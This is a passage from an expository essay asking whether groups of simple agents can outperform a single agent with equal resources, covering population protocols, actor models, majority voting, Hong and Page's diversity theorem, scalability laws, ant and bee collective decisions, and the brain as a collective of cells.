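Suppose five agents start as AAABB. The third and fourth meet and cancel, which gives AAabB. The fifth meets the third and converts it, giving AAbbB. The second and fifth cancel, giving Aabbb. Then the second meets the third, and the tie rule gives Abbbb. Four of the five agents now hold the wrong opinion. But no B is left to cancel the last A, and once that A has met each of the others in turn, the population is Aaaaa and no rule applies any more.

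The protocol works because each cancellation removes one A and one B. *A population protocol for exact majority* (2018) explains that the difference between the two sides' remaining votes therefore never changes, so the minority runs out first.

The protocol is certain to reach the right answer, but the tie rule can make it too slow to be useful when A wins narrowly. Near the end, only one A is left to turn b into a, while every meeting between an a and a b produces another b. With eleven agents split six to five and meeting at random, the population needs more than six million meetings on average to settle. Without the tie rule, it needs about 200 at most, but it can never settle a real tie.

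Earlier work had shown that agents of this kind can compute every semilinear predicate, and Angluin and colleagues proved that they can compute nothing else. A semilinear predicate is a question built from two kinds of test, using "and", "or" and "not". One test compares a weighted sum of the counts with a constant, as in "are at least a fifth of the ants carrying food?" The other concerns remainders, as in "is the number of ants even?" *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) points out that these agents cannot compute multiplication. Such a population cannot determine whether the number of As times the number of Bs equals the number of Cs, however many agents it has.

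These populations are weaker than Rule 110 because they have less usable memory. A population of a hundred anonymous agents with two states each has only 101 distinct configurations, because only the number of agents in each state matters. A row of a hundred cells has 2^100 possible patterns (about 10^30), because it matters which cell holds which bit. Limiting which agents can meet can therefore make a population more powerful. If each agent has only a bounded number of neighbours, the population can organise itself into a memory proportional to its size. Angluin and colleagues report that, of all connected arrangements, the one in which every agent can meet every other is the weakest. Blondin and colleagues found a similar gain for agents in a line that can recognise the agent next to them.

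What the agents can compute also depends on how they communicate. If agents can only observe each other, and what they see may be out of date, they can detect whether any agent started in a given state but cannot count how many did. Agents that exchange one-way messages regain the full semilinear power if each can delay reading its incoming messages until it has sent some of its own. This version is closest to the asynchronous messaging of actor systems.

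Agents with slightly more memory can do much more. *Efficient Stable Word-RAM Simulation by Population Protocols* (Gąsieniec, Grodzicki and Stachowiak, 2026) lets the number of states per agent grow as a power of the logarithm of the population. For a million agents, that logarithm is about 20. The paper proves that such a population can run any ordinary computer program whose running time and memory are also limited to a power of the logarithm, including one that multiplies two counts. The answer is correct with probability 1 and comes quickly, after a number of meetings per agent that is also a power of the logarithm. The result assumes that any agent can meet any other and that the designer knows roughly how large the population is. If the number of states grows more slowly than the logarithm and the rules do not depend on the population's size, the population can still answer only semilinear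 questions.

All of these populations outperform their best member, because one agent with a few states can't count a large crowd, but they don't outperform a single agent with equal resources. For example, an ordinary computer could determine the result of a vote among eleven agents by reading each vote once and keeping one counter.

### Networks of machines that are already universal

Whether an actor system is universal can depend on what each actor can remember. In *Decidability Problems for Actor Systems* (2014), de Boer, Jaghoori and colleagues analysed a small language in which actors can create other actors and new names. If actors can also store these names and replace them later, the language is universal. One of their examples represents a number by how many messages are waiting in an actor's queue, so the unlimited storage is in the queue rather than in the actor's stored state.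 If actors have no stored state, a general procedure can determine whether any given system will stop. No such procedure exists for universal computers (the halting problem), so systems of stateless actors are not universal, even though they can create an unlimited number of actors.

Hewitt and his colleagues assumed in 1973 that each actor was universal. On the standard account, connecting universal machines adds speed but no new computable functions. A single machine can simulate a thousand others by keeping a list of their states and all undelivered messages. It advances one machine by one step, updates the list and moves on to the next. If the order of messages could affect the result, it can choose one permitted order or try them all. The thousand machines may finish up to about a thousand times sooner, but a single machine with the same total memory and a thousand times the speed would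 match them, so the argument applies to the equal-resources baseline.

Hewitt later disputed this account. His main example is an actor that counts. Another actor sends it the messages "go" and "stop" at the same time. Whenever "go" arrives, the counter adds one to its total and sends itself another "go". When "stop" arrives, it reports the total. The counter always finishes because every message eventually arrives, but the total could be any whole number because there is no limit on how long "stop" can take. Computer scientists call this combination unbounded nondeterminism.

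A nondeterministic Turing machine, which can choose between several next steps, cannot behave this way. Gordon Plotkin explained why in 1976. The machine's possible runs form a tree that branches wherever the machine chooses among a finite number of options. If the machine could produce infinitely many different results, the tree would be infinite, and an infinite tree with finite branching must contain an endless path, which is a run that never stops. So a machine that always stops has only finitely many possible results. Hewitt concluded that actors can compute some nondeterministic functions on whole numbers that no nondeterministic Turing machine can.

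The proof is valid, but only because it assumes that every message arrives. The counter's tree also has an endless path, in which "stop" never arrives, but the assumption excludes it. A Turing machine would have the same property under a similar assumption, such as that it cannot pass over an available option forever. In practice, a computer comes just as close if it tosses a coin until it gets heads and reports the number of tosses. It can report any positive whole number, and the probability that it never stops is zero.

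Hewitt defends unbounded nondeterminism by pointing to the arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two signals arrived first and has no fixed limit on how long it takes to settle. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of programming theory, believed that nobody could build a system with it. In his 2010 paper, Hewitt promises only best efforts at delivering messages, which weakens his case, because the counter runs forever if the "stop" message gets lost.

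The counter would also not help solve problems. Its total depends on chance delays, not on the question being asked, and a Turing machine can print each possible total. Running a program for as many steps as the counter's total and checking whether it has stopped would not solve the halting problem, because the answer would be wrong whenever the total was too small, and nobody would know when that was.

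Hewitt also says that for many practical applications, simulating actors on a Turing machine is exponentially slower than running them directly. This can happen if the actors multiply. If their number doubles every round, there are about a billion after thirty rounds, and a single machine has to process them one at a time. But running them all in parallel requires a billion processors, so the gap mostly disappears when both systems have equal resources.

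A related claim is that interactive systems can compute things Turing machines cannot. When the computer scientist Peter Wegner argued this in 1994, Hewitt welcomed him "to the club" and wrote that the actor researchers had been publishing the result for two decades (*actors vs church thesis*, Hewitt, 1994). Wegner replied that he knew of no explicit discussion of it in their work and asked for specific quotations. In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Aaronson compares the later papers Wegner wrote with Dina Goldin to an announcement that Turing machines are inadequate because they cannot toast bread. He writes that a Turing machine connected to a toaster can handle the toaster's internal logic, and one connected to communication devices can handle interaction. Aaronson does not discuss Hewitt's counter, but his point applies to most of what people hope to gain from a network of computers.

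Speed still matters. *Intelligence as information processing* reports that brains and swarms could in theory do the same things, but that in practice brains process information much faster and scale much better.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Unlike Cook's cells, real parts sometimes fail. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from such parts. His basic method is to make several copies of a signal and take a majority vote. If each of three copies is independently wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time.

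The part that takes the vote can also fail. If it reverses its output 1% of the time, the total error rises to about 1.7%, and no number of extra copies can bring it below 1%. Von Neumann avoided a single final vote by replacing every wire with a bundle of wires and treating a signal as "on" if nearly all the wires in the bundle were on. Between stages, extra parts compared randomly chosen wires and pushed the bundle back towards agreement. For parts that fail once in 200 operations, he estimated an error of about 3% with 1,000 wires in each bundle, and about four in a million with 5,000.

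Three-way voting works only if the voting parts fail less than one time in six. Above that rate, each round of voting adds more errors than it removes, until the signal is lost in noise.

Voting makes the whole more reliable than its best part, but the whole still does only what its designer intended, so it gains reliability and not ability. Voting also uses thousands of times as many parts, and one well-made machine may be a better use of the same resources. The result depends on parts failing independently, so voting does not help if a power cut stops them all at once.

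### Majority votes and shared mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet had applied similar mathematics to people in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two answers, one of which is right. It assumes that each voter has the same chance of choosing correctly and that the voters' mistakes are independent. If that chance is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

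The theorem also implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter when each voter is right less than half the time. If each of the 101 voters is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time, and adding more voters would move that figure towards zero.

Condorcet's voters are all equally good, so a majority that beats the average member also beats the best one. This is not guaranteed when abilities differ, as the earlier example of five forecasting agents showed. The theorem also does not compare the group with a single voter given equal resources, such as 101 times as long to think.

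Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Voters read the same news and make the same mistakes, and copies of one language model share all their training. A common measure of the loss is the number of independent voters that would give an equally stable share of correct votes. If every pair of voters has positive correlation r, n voters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. This number cannot exceed 1/r, however many voters there are.

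Suppose the 101 voters face two kinds of question. Each voter is right 75% of the time on half of the questions, but only 45% of the time on the other half, where a common misconception misleads them. They are still right 60% of the time on average. The correlation between any two voters is about 0.09, so the 101 voters count as about ten independent ones, and a million would count as fewer than eleven.

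The majority does even worse than one would expect from that number. It answers almost all of the ordinary questions correctly but only 16% of the misleading ones, so it gets 58% right overall, while a single voter gets 60%. With more voters, the majority's accuracy falls towards 50%, because a large enough crowd is wrong on every misleading question.

The same correlation can also be almost harmless. Suppose instead that the voters are independent on most questions, but on a randomly chosen 9% of them everybody copies one person, who is right 60% of the time. The correlation is again about 0.09, but the majority is right about 94% of the time. The harm depends on whether shared errors push most voters' chances of being right below one half on particular questions, which cannot be determined from the average correlation alone.

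### The dispute over diversity and ability

Because members who think alike tend to make the same mistakes, a group can benefit from members who think differently, even if some of them are less able. Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known case for this in 2004, with a computer experiment and a theorem.

In the experiment, agents searched for a high value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three step lengths, each from 1 to 12. It looked ahead from its current point by each step length, moved if it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three steps led to an improvement. In a team, each agent started where the last one had stopped, until nobody could improve any further. Ten randomly chosen agents reached an average value of about 94.5, while the ten agents that had scored best individually reached about 92.6. The best agents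 tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

The theorem formalizes this reasoning. It assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, that for any solution short of the best, some agent can improve on it, and that one type of agent is better on average than every other. The agents come from a very large pool that contains every type. The best agents in the pool are all copies of the best type, so a team of them stops where any one of them would. A large enough random team includes every type and always reaches the best solution.

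The theorem therefore compares a diverse group with a group of the best agents, which is equivalent to its best member alone. Giving that member more time would not help, because it would still be stuck. But a single agent that could try all of the diverse group's methods in turn would do as well as the group, so the group does not beat every agent with equal resources.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it, and showed that it needed a further assumption. She argued that the theorem is trivial with this assumption added. It says that a team that always succeeds will beat copies of an agent that sometimes fails, and the assumptions already contain nearly all of this. She also attributed the experimental result to the well-known benefits of randomness in search, and objected to drawing conclusions about human diversity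 from it.

In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Singer answered part of her criticism by repeating the experiment with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible. These teams did better than random teams, which would be hard to explain if randomness were the cause. Defenders can also accept that the theorem is easy to prove and still value it for making the conditions explicit. But those conditions are demanding. When Patrick Grim, Singer and their colleagues made the landscape smoother, so that nearby points had similar values, teams of the best agents often won, because an agent that did well on one problem was then more likely to do well on the next.

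Thompson is right that the theorem is slight, and it does not show that diversity usually beats ability. But it identifies a case in which diversity helps, where able agents get stuck in the same places, other agents can find improvements from there, and everybody can recognise a better solution. The last condition holds for Hong and Page's agents, who can always read off the value of a point, but people and language models often cannot agree on which of two proposals is better.

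### Limits on coordination

Agents that disagree may still need to act on one decision. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that this can be impossible to guarantee. They considered agents that must all settle permanently on one of two options by exchanging messages with no limit on delay, as in an actor system. If even one agent may crash without warning, no deterministic procedure can ensure that the others always reach a decision.

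Agreement is difficult because agents cannot tell a crashed agent from a slow one. Suppose two agents have voted for different options and are waiting for a third. They may wait forever if it has crashed. But if they decide without it, its vote may have reached only one of them, and the two may choose differently. The proof shows that at least one starting position leaves both outcomes possible. From there, an unlucky order of deliveries can keep both possible forever, even though every message eventually arrives.

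The result holds however intelligent the agents are. A single working agent doesn't have to reach agreement with others, so a group with the same total resources is at a disadvantage, although it may survive a crash that would stop a single agent. In practice, engineers avoid the problem by setting time limits, which assume that messages usually arrive promptly, or by letting agents toss coins, which reduces the probability of never deciding to zero. The result doesn't apply to the population protocols of Angluin and colleagues, because their agents never crash and never have to declare that they have finished.

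Groups that do reach decisions still face limits on speed. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that part of a job usually has to happen in sequence. If this serial part takes a fraction s of the time one worker needs, then n workers can finish at most 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast. When 5% of a job is serial, ten workers are at most 6.9 times as fast as one, and adding more workers can never make the group more than 20 times as fast, because the serial part still takes 5% of the original time.

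Amdahl's law compares a group with one of its own members, which is an easier test than comparing it with a single worker that has the same total resources. A single worker a hundred times as fast would finish the whole job, including the serial part, a hundred times sooner, while a hundred ordinary workers would finish it only 17 times sooner. John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems, in which the serial part is often a smaller share. This makes large groups worthwhile for more tasks, but it doesn't make any particular task finish sooner.

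Amdahl's law also assumes that coordination is free. The Universal Scalability Law, which the performance analyst Neil Gunther proposed in the 1990s, adds a cost for keeping workers consistent with each other. A group of n workers then gets through

n / (1 + s(n − 1) + kn(n − 1))

times as much work as one. The term with s covers waiting for shared resources. The term with k covers exchanges between pairs of workers, and it grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Even a small k eventually outweighs the benefit of extra workers. The table uses s = 0.05 and k = 0.0005.

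| Workers | Speed-up under Amdahl's law | Speed-up under the Universal Scalability Law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 44 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 19.8 | 0.95 |

The group is fastest with 44 workers, and with 2,000 it is slower than a single worker. Gunther's formula also uses a single ordinary worker as its baseline. Engineers fit the formula to measurements, so it does not prove that every large group slows down. If k is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law.

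A swarm can limit the number of pairwise exchanges because its members communicate only with their neighbours, but information then spreads slowly. In a row of a million Rule 110 cells, a change at one end needs 999,999 steps to affect the other. In a population of a million agents that meet at random, a few dozen meetings per agent are enough for information to reach everyone. But if those agents are simple and anonymous, the population has far less usable memory than the row of cells.

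## Studies of ants, bees and other animal groups

The rules by which animals coordinate have evolved over millions of years, so animal groups are a good place to look for simple agents that do well together. Biologists have given groups and lone animals the same tasks and compared the results. The lone animal is usually an ordinary one, which is the easiest baseline for a group to beat.

### How ants settle on a trail

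*Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) describes the best-known experiment on ant trails. The researchers joined a nest to a food source by a bridge with two branches, one twice as long as the other. The first ants chose a branch at random. Within minutes, most ants were usually using the short branch.

Argentine ants lay pheromone both on the way out and on the way home. The ants that take the short branch return first, and by then they have marked it twice. Later ants follow the stronger smell and add to it, so a small lead grows. In a 1997 review, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues call this positive feedback. It stops when the colony runs out of spare foragers, the food runs low or the branch gets crowded.

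If both branches have the same length, the colony still ends up using mostly one of them, and chance decides which. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues fitted a formula to this behaviour. If a and b are the numbers of ants that have already crossed branches A and B, the next ant takes A with probability

(20 + a)² / ((20 + a)² + (20 + b)²)

After 100 crossings of A and 50 of B, the chance that the next ant takes A is 75%, compared with 63% without the squares. The squares turn a modest lead into near-total agreement. Once the counts reach 1,000 and 100, almost 99% of ants take A.

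The same feedback can trap a colony. When the researchers opened the short branch half an hour after the long one, the ants stayed on the long branch. By the formula, if 500 ants have crossed the long branch, only about one ant in 700 will try the new one. Bonabeau and colleagues note that another species, *Lasius niger*, often avoids this trap because its ants are individually intelligent enough to remember roughly where they are going. An ant halfway along the long branch notices that it is walking almost at right angles to its goal and turns back.

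Argentine ants can also adapt better than the bridge experiment suggests. In *Optimisation in a natural system*, Reid, Sumpter and Beekman (2011) built a maze based on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs. Each junction stood for an arrangement of three discs, and each path for a legal move. The maze was a metre long and offered 32,768 routes from nest to food, with the two shortest running along its outer edges. The team found that ants in an open maze tend to follow the edges anyway, which was a weakness in the design. So in one version they let the ants build a trail for an hour, then blocked both edge routes in the middle and opened a central bridge.

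According to BioEd Online, about 83% of the colonies were using at least one of the shortest paths after the first hour. An hour after the change, almost 86% of the remaining colonies had trails along the new shortest route. The ants had searched the area around the blockage instead of just following their old trail home. Colonies that had explored the maze before any food appeared adapted more easily, probably because they had already marked it with a separate exploration pheromone.

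Neither experiment compared the colony with a lone ant. The Hanoi maze is also simpler than its name suggests. Three discs have only 27 possible arrangements, and the maze joins two copies of a map of those arrangements, so a computer can check all 54 junctions in a fraction of a second. Still, the ants solved it without a map, and their method inspired a family of search algorithms called ant colony optimisation.

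### Nest choice in ants

*Temnothorax* ants live in small cavities, such as cracks in rock, and a colony of a few hundred will move if its nest is damaged. Biologists can offer the same choice of new nests to a whole colony and to a single ant, which makes these ants unusually good subjects for comparing colonies with individuals.

In 2013 Takao Sasaki and his colleagues offered ant colonies and isolated ants a choice between two nests, one darker inside than the other. These ants prefer the dark. Colonies chose the darker nest more often than lone ants did when the difference was small, but lone ants did better when it was large.

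*Temnothorax* ants scouting for a nest may simply accept or reject each one they find, without comparing it with others. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* shows that a model with only this rule reproduces the colonies' decisions. An ant that accepts a nest leads others to it, and those ants judge it for themselves. Once enough ants have gathered there (a quorum), the scouts switch to carrying their nest-mates, which is much faster than leading them.

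Suppose 60% of ants would accept the better of two nests and 55% the worse. One ant's decision is almost no evidence of which nest is better. But if each round of recruitment multiplies a nest's supporters in proportion to its acceptance rate, the better nest has 9% more supporters after one round and about 2.4 times as many after ten. When the choice is easy, a lone ant that visits both nests rarely chooses the worse one, so the colony gains little from recruitment. Its scouts may still happen to find the worse nest first and recruit so fast that the better one never catches up.

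*Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* reports simulations with the same pattern, and adds that bigger groups are more likely to include units whose acceptance threshold falls between two similar options. An ant with such a threshold accepts one nest and rejects the other without comparing them.

In 2011, Sasaki and Stephen Pratt tested whether a decoy could change ants' choice of nest. They offered ants two nests, one preferable for its darkness and the other for the size of its entrance, then added a third that was clearly worse than one of the two but not the other. A consistent chooser should ignore the decoy. Isolated ants shifted towards the nest that was clearly better than the decoy, as human shoppers often do, while colonies kept their original preference. Most ants in a colony see only one of the nests, so hardly any can make the misleading comparison.

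Colonies also cope better with many options than lone ants do. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* describes an earlier finding that a lone ant takes longer to choose between similar nests than between dissimilar ones, while a colony chooses faster when the nests are similar.

These advantages over the average member are real, but the comparison handicapped the lone ants. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* cautions that workers rarely decide anything alone and did not evolve to do so. A colony also inspects the nests many more times than one ant can. A comparison with equal resources would give a single ant as many inspections as the whole colony and some way to average them, which no ant has.

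### Dances, stop signals and quorums in honeybees

When a honeybee colony divides, the old queen leaves with roughly ten thousand workers, and they hang in a cluster from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow tree. The biologist Thomas Seeley and his colleagues have worked out most of how the scouts choose one. A scout that finds a good cavity returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. The angle of the dance gives the direction of the site, and the duration of each waggle gives the distance. Scouts dance longer for better sites. Other scouts follow a dance, visit the site and may then dance for it themselves.

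Seeley found that a scout bee dances about 15 fewer circuits after each trip, however good the site is. A scout that starts with 90 circuits will therefore dance 90, 75, 60, 45, 30 and 15, a total of 315. One that starts with 45 will dance 45, 30 and 15, a total of 90. The first site gets twice as many circuits at the start but 3.5 times as many in total. The decline also means that bees that committed early to a mediocre site stop dancing for it, whereas the Argentine ants' trail is poor at undoing early commitments.

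A honeybee swarm could deadlock between two equally good nest sites. In 2012 Seeley's group gave swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour of paint. Dancers received stop signals mostly from scouts that had visited the other box. To give this signal, a bee butts its head against the dancer and beeps briefly. A dancer that received enough signals stopped dancing. In the group's mathematical model, this mutual inhibition breaks the tie because the side that is slightly ahead stops the other side's dancers faster than it loses its own.

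The scouts make the decision at the new site. When about 20 or 30 of them are there at once, they return to the cluster and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. No bee counts the dances or waits for all the scouts to agree. The size of this quorum is a compromise, since a smaller one would save time but allow more mistakes.

In 2001 Seeley and Susannah Buhrman tested how well this works. They gave five swarms, one at a time, a choice between one large box and four that were too small to be ideal. Four of the swarms chose the large box. Swarms choosing at random would do that well less than 1% of the time. But the experiment did not compare the swarms with a single scout that had visited all five boxes. Such a scout might have chosen just as well, but it would have taken longer than a swarm to find them all.

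In a 2013 experiment by Andrew Berdahl and his colleagues, golden shiners found dark water as a school. The school benefits from numbers because its members are spread out and sense the light in many places at once. A lone fish could instead work out which way the light is fading by remembering how bright the water was a moment ago, as bacteria do with chemicals when they look for food. The school would therefore not necessarily beat a lone fish that used such a memory.

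### One puzzle for ants and people

Groups and individuals are hard to compare because most tasks suit only one of them. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025; first published online in December 2024) describes a puzzle that suits both. The solver has to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The T fits only if the solver turns it in a particular sequence, and the most obvious first move, pushing the long end through the first slit, is wrong. The researchers built the puzzle in several sizes with the same proportions. Longhorn crazy ants hauled the load because it smelled of food.

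The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) lists the group sizes as one, about seven or about 80 ants, and one, six to nine or 26 people. Some groups of people could talk, while others had to stay silent, avoid gestures and wear surgical masks and sunglasses so that they could communicate only through their pull on the load, much as the ants do. Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* takes the following approximate success rates from the paper.

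| Solver | Success | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| One ant | Very few | Solved it at all |
| About 7 ants | 50% | Solved it at all |
| About 80 ants | 100% | Solved it at all |
| One person | 60% | Solved it in under 13 attempts |
| People who could not talk | 17% | Solved it in under 13 attempts |
| People who could talk | 75% | Solved it in under 13 attempts |

The ants did better in larger groups because the load tended to keep moving in the same direction, which gave the group a short-term memory. In the team's model, an ant that has just grabbed the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls in the direction the load is already moving. Each newcomer to a group of seven changes the load's course, but one newcomer to a group of 80 makes little difference, so the load keeps going, slides along the wall it hits and often reaches the opening. People do something similar when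 they follow a maze by keeping one hand on the wall.

This improvement appears once the group grows past a certain size. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025), researchers gave crazy ants a load on a hinge and varied the load's size to change how many ants could hold it. The load moved erratically with two to four ants and swung steadily back and forth with 30 or more. Termites show another threshold when they build pillars by adding soil to pellets that already smell of pheromone. Bonabeau and colleagues explain that if there are too few builders, the smell fades before the next termite arrives and no pillar forms.

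Silent groups of people did worse than individuals. Sensors in the handles showed that the first few people to pull set the direction, in effect by majority vote, and everyone else quickly followed. The researchers suggest that people pulled towards the move they expected others to choose, which was usually the obvious one. The obvious moves in this puzzle are mostly wrong, so the vote strengthened a shared mistake, as majorities do on misleading questions in Condorcet's setting.

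The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that talking removed the loss in group performance, but a talking group still did only about as well as its average member and worse than its best. Such groups spent tens of seconds discussing a move before making it. They seem to have followed a leader without being good at picking one.

On average, people did better on the puzzle than ants. The headline that ants beat people is true only in that the best ant groups outperformed the worst human solvers. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus that one person finds the puzzle easier than a large group of ants does. An ant has at most about a million neurons, so 80 ants together have perhaps a thousandth as many as one person. A mouse has around 70 million, which would make it a closer match for the ants, but the study did not include mice.

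*Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* describes a test of the ants' method on other obstacles, in which ants carried a ring-shaped load through the gaps between small cubes scattered at random over a board. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, quotes Feinerman as saying that collective motion rolls the load past scattered rocks but would leave it stuck in a dead end, where individual ants that know the way pull it free. The group therefore succeeds partly because its members are not entirely simple.

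Another question is whether group size matters more as puzzles get harder. Popular Science reported in August 2026 that Feinerman's team had tested crazy ants on a range of mazes, keeping the weight of the load in proportion to the number of ants. Groups of nearly every size solved the easy mazes, but large groups did better on the hard ones. The team's simulations could also solve hard mazes, but someone had to adjust them for each maze, whereas the ants seemed to use the same rules throughout. The experiments covered more than one puzzle, but every task was to get a load to the nest.

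### Extra attempts, slow teams and circling ants

A group can also do better than an individual just because it makes more attempts. If an animal working alone solves a problem 20% of the time, at least one of five animals working separately will solve it 67% of the time. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* describes an experiment that allows for this. The researchers tested these small monkeys alone and in groups, and pooled the scores of the lone animals to make "virtual groups". Real groups were more likely than virtual ones to solve the problems, and did so faster. The marmosets persisted longer in company, especially on complex tasks after one of them had found the solution. This is close to an equal-resources comparison, so it is much better evidence of a group effect than a group outperforming one monkey. But marmosets are clever animals that learn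 from each other, so the result is weak evidence about simple agents.

Working together can also make ants less efficient. Buffin, Sasaki and Pratt (2018), in *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport*, note that groups of ants often carry a load more slowly and less efficiently than a lone ant carries its own. They suspected that ants surrounding a load get in each other's way because some must walk backwards or sideways, but their experiments with one to four desert ants did not support this explanation. By contrast, when weaver ants pull leaves together to make nests, each ant contributes more force as its team grows because the ants divide the labour, according to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Tiny ants crack the secret to perfect teamwork* (2025). Neither study is about problem-solving, but together they show that adding members can either improve or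 worsen performance, even among ants.

The most famous failure occurs in army ants, which are nearly blind and follow the trail of the ants in front. If rain or an obstacle cuts a group off from the main column, its leaders can run into the group's own trail and follow it, so that the whole group walks in a circle. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described a circle in Guyana that was about 370 metres around and took an ant two and a half hours to complete. Many of the ants walked until they died. Each ant was following a rule that almost always works well. The group could not detect that it was walking in a circle, because no ant represents the whole route and more ants only make the trail stronger.

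Natural selection has made such failures rare by adjusting the rules to the conditions a species usually meets. Bonabeau and colleagues note that selection can act on details such as how readily ants respond to a smell or how fast a pheromone evaporates. A trail that evaporates quickly needs more ants to maintain it, so evaporation rate and colony size may have evolved together. They also stress that a self-organised system need not be useful, and the useful ones in nature are those that survived selection.

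Ant colonies and bee swarms are good at finding food, choosing homes and moving things, which their ancestors had to do in every generation. This seriously limits what they can show about general intelligence. Natural selection took millions of years to produce a few such abilities, and a designer who wanted thousands of them would need a much faster way to find the rules each agent should follow.

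### The brain as a collective of cells

The human brain is the strongest biological reason to think that simple parts can together produce general intelligence. It has about 86 billion neurons, and each responds to signals from other cells by sending signals of its own.

Some evidence suggests that swarms and brains make decisions in similar ways. The bees' stop signals resemble circuits in which groups of neurons supporting different choices inhibit each other until one group dominates. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation* reports that models of how individual vertebrates choose can also be applied to an ant colony's decisions. Starlings, for example, seem to choose between two sources of food without any special process for comparing them.

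In *Intelligence as information processing*, Carlos Gershenson formally compares brains with swarms. He calls an agent intelligent if it transforms information in ways that increase its "satisfaction", a number from 0 to 1 that measures how fully it has achieved its goals. An observer decides what the goals are and where the agent's boundaries lie, so a colony can count as one agent. He describes both brains and swarms as "computing networks", in which nodes (neurons or insects) process information and edges carry it. He finds no difference in principle between the two, but large differences in speed and in the capacity to grow.

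A rough calculation shows how much more signalling happens in a human brain than in an ant colony. Suppose each of a million ants meets another every ten seconds, which makes 50,000 meetings a second. If each neuron in a human brain fires once a second and reaches only a thousand others, the brain carries 86 trillion signals a second, nearly two billion times as many. A meeting between ants may convey more than one nerve impulse does, but not two billion times more. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) also notes that signals that carry more information are more prone to error, and that the resources needed for communication can rise steeply with the size of the group.

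Swarms are slower than brains, but a deeper difference is that neurons mostly stay in place. In 2019 Ricard Solé, Melanie Moses and Stephanie Forrest distinguished "solid" brains, whose units have fixed positions and lasting connections, from "liquid" brains, such as ant colonies and the immune system, whose units move around and interact briefly. In actor terms, a neuron keeps nearly the same long list of acquaintances for years, while an ant's list changes from second to second.

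Lasting connections let a network store what it learns. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of simple on-off units that holds memories in the strengths of the links between them. When two units are often active together, the link between them strengthens, and the network can later restore a whole pattern from a fragment. A network of 1,000 units can hold about 140 random patterns in its roughly 500,000 links. If the units changed places at random, the links would join the wrong pairs and the memories would be lost. Similarly, two ants that learned something about each other could not use it if they never met again. The anonymous populations in the mathematical results had little memory for a similar reason.

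Learning seems to matter even more than wiring. The human genome contains about six billion bits of information, and the brain has at least 100 trillion connections, so genes cannot specify the strength of each one. Development and experience have to supply most of the detail. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, wired almost identically in every individual, but it has only a small set of behaviours and is not generally intelligent.

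The number of neurons alone doesn't explain general intelligence. About 80% of human neurons are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, and a few people have grown up without one. They usually have trouble with movement and speech, and often with some kinds of thinking, but they can hold conversations and live fairly ordinary lives. The way the other 20% of neurons connect evidently contributes far more to general intelligence than their share of the total suggests.

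Some swarms can learn. Individual ants have memories, and Nigel Franks and his colleagues found in 2004 that *Temnothorax* colonies moved to a new nest faster if they had moved several times recently. The immune system is a stronger example. Its cells travel through the body, and those that recognise an invader multiply and leave descendants that may respond to the same invader decades later. A liquid network can therefore learn a great deal without fixed connections, although the immune system learns only which molecules to attack. This works because each cell can carry its own piece of the memory wherever it goes. A memory of how to prove a theorem would probably be harder to divide this way.

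*The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* identifies another problem with reasoning from brains to swarms. A neuron never faces the problems a brain faces, whereas an animal and its group often face the same ones. Group behaviour also evolved after individual cognition, so the members may already have the abilities the group needs. Neurons are also more complex than the argument assumes. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate the input-output behaviour of one detailed model of a cortical neuron.

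A swarm with the brain's lasting connections, fast signals and years of learning would be a neural network, so its success would be evidence for neural networks. A loose swarm would need another way to store and combine what it learns, and no known animal group has one that works across many kinds of problem.

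## Experiments with human groups

An experimenter can easily change how people in a group communicate. Evolution has fixed how an ant responds to pheromone, but twelve people can guess alone, see each other's guesses, talk in pairs or split up into linked chat rooms. Human groups are therefore a good way to learn how much the connections between members contribute. But because people are far more capable than ants, these experiments are evidence about groups of capable members, not about swarms of simple agents.

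### Averaging guesses

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a livestock fair. The median guess was within 1% of the truth. Averages are often accurate because guesses that are too high partly cancel out those that are too low.

Arithmetic guarantees part of this success. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, rely on a simple identity:

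squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the members − diversity

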